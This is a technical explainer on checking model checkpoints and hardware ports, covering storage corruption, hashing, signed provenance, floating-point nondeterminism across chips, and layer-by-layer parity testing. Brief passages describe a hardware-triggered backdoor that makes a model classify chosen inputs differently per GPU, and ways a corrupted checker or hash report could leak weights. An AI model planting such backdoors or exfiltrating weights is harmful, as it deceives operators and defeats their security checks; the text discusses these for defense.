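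The published rates of storage corruption are old. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study in which CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 MB permanently corrupted. At that rate, roughly one byte in a billion, a 14 TB checkpoint would contain about 17 KB of damaged data on average. Most copies would probably have none, since the study's 500 errors were found on 100 of 3,000 machines.

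For processors, the same paper cites Meta's estimate that about one machine in 1,000 is affected. *ITHICA* (2026) describes more than 3,000 servers that Google has quarantined, out of a fleet with many millions of CPUs. The two figures aren't comparable, because Google's group includes machines that are only under suspicion, and servers constantly join and leave it.

Evidence from AI training is more recent but also second-hand. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B to silent corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts Meta's figure at 1.4 percent of unexpected interruptions, which matches six of the 419 that Meta recorded.

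Meta used 16,384 GPUs, so it found one event per 147,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a conversion that keeps 64 GPUs busy for ten minutes would have about a three-in-a-million chance of an error, and ByteDance's 190 resharding cases a day would produce one bad file in about five years. The true error rate could be higher, because Meta could count only the errors it noticed, or lower, because copying involves much less arithmetic than training. Either way, computing the hashes is a small burden compared with serving a damaged model for months.

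The reference hash should come from the program that first saved the checkpoint, and a different machine should hash the output. Otherwise, a machine could misread a weight, hash the wrong value and then write it, and the two hashes would still match. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run on computers around the world that followed this approach. The training machines published a SHA-256 hash for each checkpoint, and every inference machine computed its own after joining the downloaded shards. If the hashes differed, the inference machine discarded the checkpoint and tried the next one.

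Hashes can't detect corruption that happened before the first one was taken. *SCOUT* (2026) points out that a checksum can confirm that the stored bytes match the captured ones, but not that the training state was numerically correct. Its system, also called SCOUT, repeats selected training computations and resumes only from checkpoints that these repeats support. For mixture-of-experts models, a saved checkpoint remains a candidate until another cycle of repeats has finished, because the first cycle may have missed something. A conversion pipeline can't repeat training computations, so it has to start from a checkpoint that the training team has already accepted.

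### Signed records of inputs and code

Comparing hashes shows whether two files match. An investigator may also need to know, months later, which checkpoint a file came from and which program made it. A digitally signed record can provide this information, and anyone with the signer's public key can detect later changes to it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the Open Source Security Foundation's format for this. The signature covers a list of file names and their hashes. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025. Kaggle, a site that hosts models and datasets, creates a signature on upload.

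The format suits finished models better than resharding. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the accompanying software, can hash files and parts of files but not yet individual tensors. Resharding changes every file, so the old signature can't verify the new checkpoint even if all the weights are intact. By default, the software records each signature in a public log. It also supports private logs and ordinary signing keys, and a company with secret models would want one of these.

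In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac said version 1.2 was coming soon. He leads the foundation's AI working group and works on security at OpenAI. Version 2 is supposed to combine many signed statements in one file, including that one model is a quantized copy of another, which is the record a converter needs. The group has not settled on a layout. Its first proposal puts each statement on its own line, and Maruseac sees a risk that someone could delete a line.

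SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has a format for recording how a program produced a file. The format is designed for software builds, but its main fields fit a conversion well.

| Field | Possible entry for a conversion |
|---|---|
| `subject` | Names and hashes of the new files |
| `buildType` | The conversion procedure |
| `externalParameters` | Target format, number type and layout |
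| `resolvedDependencies` | Hashes of the original checkpoint, the converter and its libraries |
| `builder.id` | The service that ran the conversion |

At Level 3, the highest for builds, SLSA requires a complete list of the parameters that users can set. The list of inputs is only "best effort", so a company would need its own rule rejecting any conversion whose record lacks the hash of the original checkpoint. SLSA (2025) added requirements for writing and reviewing source code in version 1.2, released that November. Even a complete record depends on the conversion service reporting truthfully, and it doesn't guarantee the quality of the code. If an approved converter swaps two matrices, the record will correctly identify the converter but won't show the error.

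### What the report gives away

A report with one hash per tensor is small. Hashes for Mixtral's 995 tensors take up 32 KB, about five minutes of output at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour. Tensor names and shapes reveal the model's architecture, which a company may want to keep secret. The hashes also show which tensors changed between two versions and let anyone who obtains a stolen copy confirm that it is genuine.

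Nobody can recover a large block of unknown weights from its hash, but an attacker can recover a small one by guessing. A single bfloat16 number has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker could hash them all and see which one matches. If engineers could request the hash of any slice, they could read out the model one number at a time. The pipeline therefore has to fix the blocks in advance and keep the hashes of small blocks inside the pipeline. It can also mix a secret key into every hash, so that guessing is useless without the key.

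A corrupted checking program could also put pieces of the weights where the hashes belong, and a reviewer couldn't tell, because real hashes look random too. With 190 reports of 32 KB a day, this would leak about 2.2 GB a year. If each report contained only a root hash and a pass or fail result, the leak would be about 2 MB a year.

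## Why do identical weights give different results on different hardware, and how much does it matter?

Matching hashes prove that two files hold the same weights, but not that two machines will compute the same answers from them. Different chips usually produce slightly different numbers even when nothing is wrong, and this occasionally changes which word the model outputs. The right tolerance for a parity test depends on how large these harmless differences normally are.

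### Addition that depends on order

Most of the differences come from addition. A computer rounds after every step, so a total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so a result between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1. Starting with 1 therefore gives a total of 1, while adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078.

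| Order | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043 rounds up | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1.0016 rounds down to 1 | 1.0027 rounds down | 1 |

In float32, both orders give the same result to the last bit, but order still changes the result of other sums. For example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.2, while 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 gives the next larger float32 number. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, adds the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in thousands of random orders and gets 102 different totals.

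This can happen in many places in a language model. For instance, each number that comes out of Mixtral's query matrix is a sum of 4,096 products.

### Kernels that split sums differently

A kernel can divide a sum of thousands of numbers into parts, let many GPU cores add the parts at the same time, and then combine the subtotals. Adding the numbers one after another would leave most of the GPU idle. One kernel might divide 100 numbers into five groups of 20, for example, while another uses four groups of 25. The two kernels would round at different points and could get different totals.

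*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contains many kernels for multiplying matrices and selects one based on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. The same program can therefore add numbers in a different order on a newer GPU.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) shows the effect with a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01, so the squares of the entries should add up to exactly 1. Computing this sum through a matrix multiplication gave 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Float32 numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's result is one step below 1 and the H100's is 16 steps below. The A100's result is as accurate as float32 allows, because the format stores 0.01 as a slightly smaller number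 and 0.99999994 is the closest float32 value to the sum of the stored entries' squares. The paper attributes the gap to the kernels, which group the intermediate results differently on the two GPUs. It also finds that someone who can alter a model before deployment can make it classify chosen inputs differently on different GPUs.

The arithmetic circuits also differ. A GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instruction follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and gives the same bits on every generation. But most matrix multiplication in language models runs on the GPU's matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. According to Cooper and colleagues, these cut off digits that the standard would round, and the number of digits they keep internally varies between generations. NVIDIA does not officially document this behavior.

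### Default precision and compilers

Programmers often use the default precision for matrix multiplication, which depends on the chip. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) lists the defaults for float32 matrices in JAX, a numerical library from Google. The last column of the table is a calculated example.

| Hardware | Format used for the multiplication | 1.003 × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
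| Intel CPU | float32 | 1,003 |
| NVIDIA GPU | TF32 | 1,002.93 |
| Google TPU (Google's own AI chip) | bfloat16 | 1,000 |

These differences are much larger than those caused by the order of additions. Engineers who compare a TPU with a GPU without changing the setting are therefore comparing number formats as well as chips.

The compiler, which turns a program into instructions for a particular chip, adds more variation. XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, does not fix the order in which it adds the terms of a sum. On GPUs it can also autotune, which means timing several kernels during compilation and keeping the fastest. Some kernels are almost equally fast, so compiling the same program twice can select different ones. Cooper and colleagues ran one such search for nine matrix shapes on three types of GPU, and all three types got the same settings for only three of the shapes. Repeating the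 search on a single GPU changed the settings for one of the nine shapes.

Even short programs can give different results when built with different vendors' compilers. In *Testing GPU Numerics*, Zahid, Laguna and Le (2024) ran thousands of short, randomly generated programs on an NVIDIA V100 and an AMD MI250X. They report differences in 0.98 percent of double-precision runs and 9 percent of float32 runs. These percentages count each test as two runs, one per GPU, so the share of comparisons that differed was twice as high.

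Nearly all the float32 differences, 13,877 of 14,188, occurred under "fast math", a setting that lets a compiler break the rules of the standard to make code run faster. Without it, fewer than one float32 comparison in 200 disagreed. Some of the remaining differences were large. In a double-precision test, a function that rounds up to the next whole number turned a tiny positive number into 1 on the AMD system and 0 on the NVIDIA one. The program then divided by this result, which gave infinity on the NVIDIA system. The test programs were random and often used extreme values, so these rates don't carry over to language models. But the example shows that engineers who move a model to another vendor's chip have to check the mathematical functions too.

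### Batch size and the number of GPUs

A single GPU can also give different answers to the same question. An inference server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels that run a language model normally add numbers in a fixed order as long as the batch size stays the same. When other users' requests change the batch size, the kernels may split their sums differently, which can change the answer. Another common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU, the results matched in every bit.

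The number of GPUs matters for a similar reason. Tensor parallelism can divide a sum among GPUs, as when the matrix in the first section was split between its rows, and four GPUs add the parts in a different order than two do. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. A checkpoint can therefore pass every hash comparison after resharding and still produce different text under its new layout.

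### From a rounding error to a different word

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the token with the highest score. Rounding can change that choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run with the same question, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Once the two runs pick different tokens, each continues from different text, and the answers usually diverge further.

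Cooper and colleagues measured how often two tokens are close enough for this to happen. The margin is the difference between the two highest logits. A margin of 0.1 means that the leading token is about 11 percent more probable than the runner-up, and roughly 1 percent of tokens have a smaller margin than that. For small margins, the share is nearly proportional to the size:

$$P(\text{margin}<x)\approx\rho x,\qquad \rho\ \text{between}\ 0.06\ \text{and}\ 0.17.$$

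Suppose that moving to another GPU shifts the margin by $\Delta$. The token flips only if the shift is larger than the margin and goes in the right direction, which it does about half the time. The chance of a flip at one token, and the chance that an answer of $L$ tokens differs somewhere, are then roughly

$$p\approx\tfrac12\,\rho\,|\Delta|\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-p)^{L}.$$

With ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, the median shift was 0.063. For $\rho=0.1$, that gives a chance of about 0.3 percent per token, 27 percent for an answer of 100 tokens and 96 percent for one of 1,000. When the computation ran in float32, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S, another NVIDIA data-center GPU, was 0.000018, which lowers the chance for 1,000 tokens to about 0.1 percent. The paper's own calculation uses all the measured margins and shifts, and the rate it predicted was typically about 1.5 times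 the observed one.

According to this formula, ten times more precision makes flips ten times rarer but never rules them out. Only identical arithmetic can do that.

### How often language models change their answers

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The weights and questions stayed the same, and all the models used greedy decoding. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 configurations on two sets of mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

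| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, float32 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure looks alarming, but AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, answering all 30 afresh would by itself produce a standard deviation of

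$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx 9.1\ \text{points}.$$

The same model's accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500 varied by about 1 point, even though more than 90 percent of its bfloat16 answers diverged at some token. In float32, only 2.2 percent diverged. Answer length also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens on a typical AIME'24 problem for both reasoning models.

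Averaging removes most of the effect on scores. Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens with some randomness and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME'24 problem. In bfloat16, the standard deviation between configurations was then below 1 point for all four models. These runs varied the batch size and the number of GPUs but not the type of GPU. Changing the configuration evidently alters single answers much more often than average quality, at least in small models. Yuan and colleagues did not run large-scale tests on models with more than 70 billion parameters.

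A larger model behaved much the same. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Cooper and colleagues ran three models, with three to eight billion parameters, on three generations of NVIDIA GPU (the A100, L40S and H100), using four sets of questions. In bfloat16, between 31 and 100 percent of the answers differed between at least two of the GPUs, depending on the model and the questions.

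They also traced some differences to the prompt rather than to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. Until the researchers held the date constant, up to 37.6 percent of the answers appeared to depend on the GPU for this reason alone.

### The price of repeatable answers

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests they process together. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab uses one kernel configuration for all batch sizes. For attention, a typical kernel splits the earlier tokens into however many equal parts will keep the GPU busy, such as four parts of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead. With a size of 256, for example, it splits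 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, regardless of load.

With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to attention. The developers had not put much work into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, for the widely used inference program SGLang. Batch-invariant kernels make repeated runs match on one type of GPU with one software version, but a different type of GPU may still give different bits.

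Float32 makes differences between GPUs rare, but Yuan and colleagues found that it doubles both memory use and inference time. Their method, LayerCast, uses 34 percent less memory than full float32 by storing the weights in bfloat16 and converting each matrix to float32 just before using it. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, at most 0.51 percent of answers differed between GPUs under LayerCast. The numbers behind those answers differed almost everywhere, though, because each GPU still used its own kernels.

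Cooper and colleagues went further with ReproFuse, a set of kernels that fixes the order of additions in every multiplication by a weight matrix. When a kernel splits a sum, it also combines the subtotals in a fixed order. The kernels use only the standard multiply-and-add instruction and run with the same settings on every GPU. The three generations of GPU produced identical bits on all seven test multiplications. When models generated complete answers, the output still differed between GPUs on only one problem across all 12 combinations of model and question set. The researchers traced that difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace.

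ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is a slow baseline. ReproFuse also doesn't use tensor cores, which are the main reason modern GPUs multiply matrices so quickly. A company would be unlikely to want to serve a large model this way, but it could use such kernels for a short test.

Another option is to imitate the hardware. Hawkeye, a 2026 system by Cooper and colleagues, reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU. An engineer could use it to check whether a GPU computed what it should have, but it is at least ten times slower.

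Small differences also matter in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another trains the model on them. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, so the model learns from answers drawn from a slightly different distribution than the one being trained. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. It ran smoothly when the researchers either applied a statistical correction or made the two programs' results identical bit for bit.

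### AlphaFold 3 on six platforms

The language-model studies don't show how much of the difference comes from the chip and how much from recompiling the program. Pazienza separated the two for AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. The model generates no text, and each prediction runs on a single device, so the study doesn't cover the effects of splitting a model among processors.

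For each input and seed (the number that determines the random choices), AlphaFold 3 produces five candidate structures and ranks them by its own confidence. The study used two generations of TPU (v5e and v6e), three NVIDIA GPUs (L4, A100 and H100) and an Intel CPU, with the same weights, inputs, seeds and settings on every platform. The main part covered 60 proteins, each bound to a small molecule, with five seeds per protein, for 300 predictions per platform. Pazienza registered the plan before the main runs and added the A100, the H100 and most of the CPU runs in follow-ups.

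A prediction counted as correct if the small molecule lay within 2 ångströms (about two atom widths) of its measured position and the structure passed a set of validity checks.

| Change | Different structure ranked first | Correctness switched |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiling on either TPU | 0% | 0% |
| Recompiling on the L4 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| TPU v6e to L4 | 20.7% | 3.3% |
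| New seed on the TPU v6e | – | 9.7% |

The dash is there because candidates from different seeds don't correspond to one another. In the follow-ups, the A100 and the H100 ranked different structures first in 20.7 percent of predictions, and the L4 and the CPU did so in 19.2 percent. The L4 and the A100 differed in 12 percent, which was not clearly more than the rate from recompiling on the A100 alone.

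When the top-ranked candidate changed, the small molecule usually moved by less than 0.2 ångströms. Predictions rarely switched between correct and incorrect. When they did, it was nearly always because the validity check results changed, while the molecule was within 2 ångströms on both platforms. These switches were not clearly more common between the TPU v6e and the L4 than after recompiling on the L4. Changing the random seed had almost three times the effect of changing the chip.

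As in language models, near-ties seem to be the cause. In half of all predictions, the two best confidence scores differed by 0.0012 or less, and moving to another platform typically shifted a score by a quarter to a half of that amount. The two TPUs disagreed 38 percent of the time in the fifth of predictions with the smallest gaps, compared with 7 percent in the fifth with the largest. Pazienza also added random noise inside the model on a single TPU, and noise about twice as large as bfloat16's maximum rounding error changed the top structure about as often as switching platforms did.

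The TPU v5e and the L4 returned different structures in 26 percent of cases with one seed and in 48 percent with twenty, because more seeds produce more candidates, and a larger set of candidates contains more near-ties.

Making XLA use deterministic operations removed the effect of recompiling on the L4 but increased running time by 3 to 12 percent. It did not reduce the disagreement between the L4 and the TPU v6e, which still differed in 21 percent of predictions.

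Agreement between platforms required both running AlphaFold 3's trunk in float32 and computing matrix products at full precision. The trunk, the large part of the network that processes the input, normally runs in bfloat16. With only the trunk changed to float32, the TPU v6e and the L4 still disagreed in 20 percent of predictions, because each chip used its default precision for matrix products. With only the matrix products changed to full precision, they disagreed in 20.7 percent, because that setting does not affect a bfloat16 trunk. With both changes, the rate was 0.3 percent for this pair and between 0.3 and 2 percent across all ten pairs of the five accelerators.

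This took about 50 percent more time and did not make the predictions more accurate. On all five accelerators, 70.7 percent of predictions were correct, compared with 70 to 71 percent before. The study can't show which operation causes the differences. Except between the two TPUs, each change of platform changed the chip, the compiler and the default settings together.

These percentages apply only to AlphaFold 3 and shouldn't be extended to language models, which generate thousands of tokens in sequence, each depending on the ones before. But the study shows why a comparison between two chips needs a baseline. An engineer who saw a 12 percent difference between the L4 and the A100, without knowing that recompiling on the A100 already produces a 10 percent difference, would wrongly attribute the compiler's effect to the new chip.

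### Identical bits, identical choices or equal quality

People can mean three different things when they say that a model gives the same results on two machines.

The strictest meaning of "the same result" is identical bits, which is reasonable to require when the same compiled program runs twice on the same hardware with the same batch. In Pazienza's main study, such reruns produced identical output files except for a timestamp. A mismatch would have meant a fault in the machine or the test. Getting identical bits on different chips requires kernels that fix the order of every addition. Cooper and colleagues achieved this for the weight matrices on GPUs from one vendor, but describe agreement across vendors as an open problem.

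In a looser sense, results are identical if the model picks the same token or ranks the same structure first, even when the underlying numbers differ. With AlphaFold 3's trunk in float32 and full-precision matrix products, the choice matched across the five accelerators in 98 to 99.7 percent of predictions, but no structure had identical coordinates on any two of them. For language models, this standard is harder to meet as answers get longer, because a single near-tie between tokens can change the rest of the text.

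The loosest meaning is equal quality, where the model gets the same share of answers right. Users probably care most about this, and ordinary bfloat16 inference seems to meet it once the test is large enough. But equal quality is weak evidence that a port is correct. AlphaFold 3's success rate stayed within one percentage point on all five accelerators even though many of the top-ranked structures changed, so a small fault could also leave the average almost unchanged. Detecting a small drop also takes a large test. If a model solves about half the problems and its answers on the two systems are independent, a drop of one percentage point reaches two standard errors only after about 20,000 problems on each system.

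## How is a port to a new accelerator tested layer by layer?

Engineers who port a model to a new kind of chip compare its intermediate results with those from a trusted platform, and look for the first layer where the difference is larger than rounding can explain. These results contain much more information than benchmark scores. For one prompt of 1,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 131 million numbers at the layer outputs alone. A benchmark may need thousands of problems to expose a small fault, because it reduces every long answer to right or wrong.

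Such a comparison tests the port on particular inputs but doesn't prove it correct for all inputs, and current verification software can't supply that proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight automatic verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers reached the correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and a wrong one in 3 percent. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

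### From the whole model to one operation

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Give both platforms the same weights, token numbers and random seed.
2. Run the model in float32 on a trusted platform, often a CPU. This run is the reference.
3. Run it there again in the format that the new chip will use, usually bfloat16. The difference from the reference shows how much error rounding normally causes.
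4. Run it on the new chip and record every layer's output.
5. Compare the layers in order, and find the first whose error is well above the normal rounding error.
6. Test the operations inside that layer one at a time, each with its input from the reference run.

Making the weights identical takes care, because a loader may skip a tensor without stopping. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing system of the same name at Amazon. The system fills every weight with NaN, the code for an undefined number, before loading a checkpoint, so a skipped tensor is obvious.

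The reference should be a float32 run because the old platform can be less accurate than the new one. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) compared new GPU kernels with PyTorch's standard ones. Between 4.5 and 11 percent of the standard kernels' outputs differed from a float32 reference by more than 1 percent, while none of the new kernels' outputs did. An engineer who used the standard kernels as the reference would have wrongly attributed these errors to the new ones.

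Running a large model in float32 takes a lot of memory. Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides a debugging program for models on Trainium, its own line of AI accelerators. According to AWS's *Accuracy debugger tools*, the program loads both float32 and bfloat16 copies of the model on the CPU. For a trillion-parameter model, the two copies would take 6 TB of main memory. Plumbline avoids this by testing only the first layers of the real model, enough to include every type of layer.

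Before comparing layer outputs, the tester has to reassemble each one, much as in resharding. Chips can also pad or reorder the output. AWS's *Tensor Compare Design* mentions vectors padded from 2,048 to 2,304 numbers to suit the hardware. On Trainium3, the kernels for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, store the vectors in a shuffled order. A tester who did not undo both changes would see enormous errors in a correct port.

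When the platforms generate text, comparing their layers is meaningless once they have picked different tokens. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the computation that produces the first new token. AWS's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design* uses teacher forcing, which gives both platforms the reference run's tokens at every step. With teacher forcing, a large error at the first new token suggests a fault in the code that processes the prompt. If errors appear only at later tokens, the fault is probably in the code that generates them or in the key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens.

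In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) traced one difference down to individual chip instructions. They ran a matrix multiplication from a small language model on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210, producing 15,552 outputs on each.

| Method of multiplication | Outputs that differed |
|---|---|
| Each vendor's own library | 14,738 |
| Shared kernel, blocks of the sum in a fixed order | 15,211 |
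| Shared kernel, one product at a time | 0 |

With the fixed block order, the outputs already differed after the first block, so the difference had to come from the matrix instructions, which add up the products within a block. No output differed by more than 0.00005, so the difference was not a bug.

Recording the layers can change the program being tested. vLLM's *MSProbe Debugging Guide*, which covers Huawei's recording tool, requires the server to run in eager mode, executing operations one by one instead of as a compiled whole. AWS warns that requesting a recording of every module at once forces a recompilation. A fault that arises when the compiler merges several operations may therefore disappear during recording, so the last comparison should use the unmodified production program.

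### Isolated and accumulated errors

In a normal run, each layer receives the previous layer's output, including its errors. Such a run shows how large the total error becomes, but every layer after a fault may look faulty too. To isolate a layer, the tester gives it the input that the same layer received in the reference run. Any remaining difference between the two outputs comes from that layer.

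*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses both methods to compare training on many GPUs with training on one. In one case, tensor parallelism caused the embedding module to select the wrong vectors for some tokens. In a normal run, activations (the outputs of layers and modules) and gradients differed in almost every layer. The program then gave each module the same generated input in both setups, and this pointed to the embedding module.

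The error in this case was largest in the first few layers and shrank as it passed through later, correct layers, so a test of the final output alone could have missed it. Conversely, a difference that looks harmless in one layer can change which expert a later layer chooses, so a port needs both kinds of run.

### What each error measure misses

Let $r_i$ be a layer's outputs in the reference run and $t_i$ the same outputs on the new chip. Four common measures are

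$$\max_i|t_i-r_i|,\qquad \max_i\frac{|t_i-r_i|}{|r_i|},\qquad \frac{\lVert t-r\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert},\qquad \frac{t\cdot r}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Four measures of how closely a layer's outputs match are the maximum absolute error, the maximum relative error, the overall relative error and the cosine similarity. The norm $\lVert r\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared outputs. A fifth measure counts the steps between two output values in the chip's number format. Bfloat16, for example, has 128 steps between 1 and 2.

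The table applies the measures to three invented cases. The layer has 4,096 outputs, and the correct value of each is 1 or −1, except for one output in the last case, which should be 0.001.

| Measure | All outputs 1.6% too large | One output is 0 | 0.001 becomes 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute error | 0.016 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Maximum relative error | 1.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall relative error | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.002% |
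| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| Largest number of bfloat16 steps | 2 | 16,256 | 128 |

Cosine similarity measures only direction, so it misses any error that multiplies all outputs by the same factor. The overall relative error can be the same for a small error in every output as for one completely wrong output. The maximum relative error can be as large for a negligible change near zero as for a completely wrong output, and the step count also exaggerates changes near zero. The maximum absolute error distinguishes these three cases, but its meaning depends on the size of the outputs. AWS divides it by the largest reference output, but if a layer produces one huge value, this makes errors in all the other outputs look small.

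For the model's final output, testers can compare the probabilities $p$ (reference) and $q$ (new chip) of all tokens with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions match. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so KL correctly stays the same, while a comparison of raw logits shows an error. But KL barely changes when a near-tie flips. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 percent on one chip and the reverse on the other, KL is only 0.000008, yet greedy decoding picks a different token on each chip.

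### Setting a tolerance from rounding noise

Engineers can set a tolerance for each layer by measuring its normal noise on the trusted platform and allowing some multiple of it. A single fixed tolerance doesn't suit every layer, because rounding errors build up through the model and depend on the number format.

AWS divides the new chip's error by the error of an ordinary bfloat16 run on the CPU, measuring both against float32. A ratio near 1 means that the chip adds little error beyond the usual rounding, and the program flags ratios of 1.5 or more. In AWS's sample reports, the last layer has a relative error of 0.38, far above a fixed limit of 0.01, but the same layer passes the ratio test with a ratio of 1.14.

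TTrace estimates the noise without a second number format. It runs the reference twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error, and measures how much each layer's output changes. The paper proves that the expected error grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, as long as no layer greatly amplifies small changes. For transformers, it proves this condition only for newly initialized weights. In the experiments, rounding errors stayed near the size of a single bfloat16 rounding error through 128 layers, while the two bugs shown for comparison caused errors about 100 times that size.

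Plumbline measures the variation between repeated runs and the difference between bfloat16 and float32. It treats the larger of the two as the noise level and allows errors up to four times that. Wen and colleagues checked this limit on three models and three training programs. Without a known defect, errors reached at most 3.44 times the noise, while the smallest error among defects that failed the check was 4.35 times, so the margin is thin. The 4.35 figure also excludes any defect small enough to pass.

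| Test | Noise estimate | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, layer comparison | bfloat16 against float32 on a CPU | 1.5 times |
| AWS, automatic debugger | Same | 3 times |
| TTrace | Reference run with slightly changed input | Set for each tensor |
| Plumbline, gradients | Larger of two measured noise levels | 4 times |
| AWS, fixed limits for logits | None | 1.1% for the top 5 tokens, 5% for all |

AWS's final verdict on the logits is more lenient than its ratios suggest. As AWS's *Accuracy Debugging Design* explains, a port passes if it meets any one of three conditions. It can stay within the fixed limits, or its errors can vary no more than those of the CPU's bfloat16 run, or the two sets of errors can have nearly the same distribution. To test the last condition, the program sorts each set of errors into a histogram with shares $p_i$ and $q_i$ and requires

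$$\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}\ge 0.99.$$

This combines the errors of many prompts, so a severe error at one token can go unnoticed among thousands of normal ones. The 1.5-fold ratio for single tokens doesn't affect the verdict, but it appears in the report and an engineer should look at it.

Tolerances also need testing. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline inserts that fault into a copy of the data and accepts the check only if the check detects it. It also keeps the rules fixed for each version of the system, so nobody can loosen a tolerance after seeing a result.

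### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a four-layer model runs on a new chip, and rounding normally causes an error of 0.10 percent in each layer. The errors are independent, and later layers pass them on unchanged, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The numbers in the table are invented, and the errors are overall relative errors.

| Layer | Error with reference input | Multiple of normal noise | Cosine similarity | Accumulated error | Multiple of accumulated noise |
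|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 1 | 1.0000 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10% | 1 | 1.0000 | 0.14% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.00% | 20 | 0.9998 | 2.00% | 12 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 1 | 1.0000 | 2.01% | 10 |

Layer 3 has twenty times its expected error, but its cosine similarity still rounds to 1.000. For a small relative error $e$ at right angles to the correct output, cosine similarity is about $1-e^2/2$, so a 10 percent error lowers it only to 0.995. Layer 4 looks faulty in the normal run but works correctly when given the reference input.

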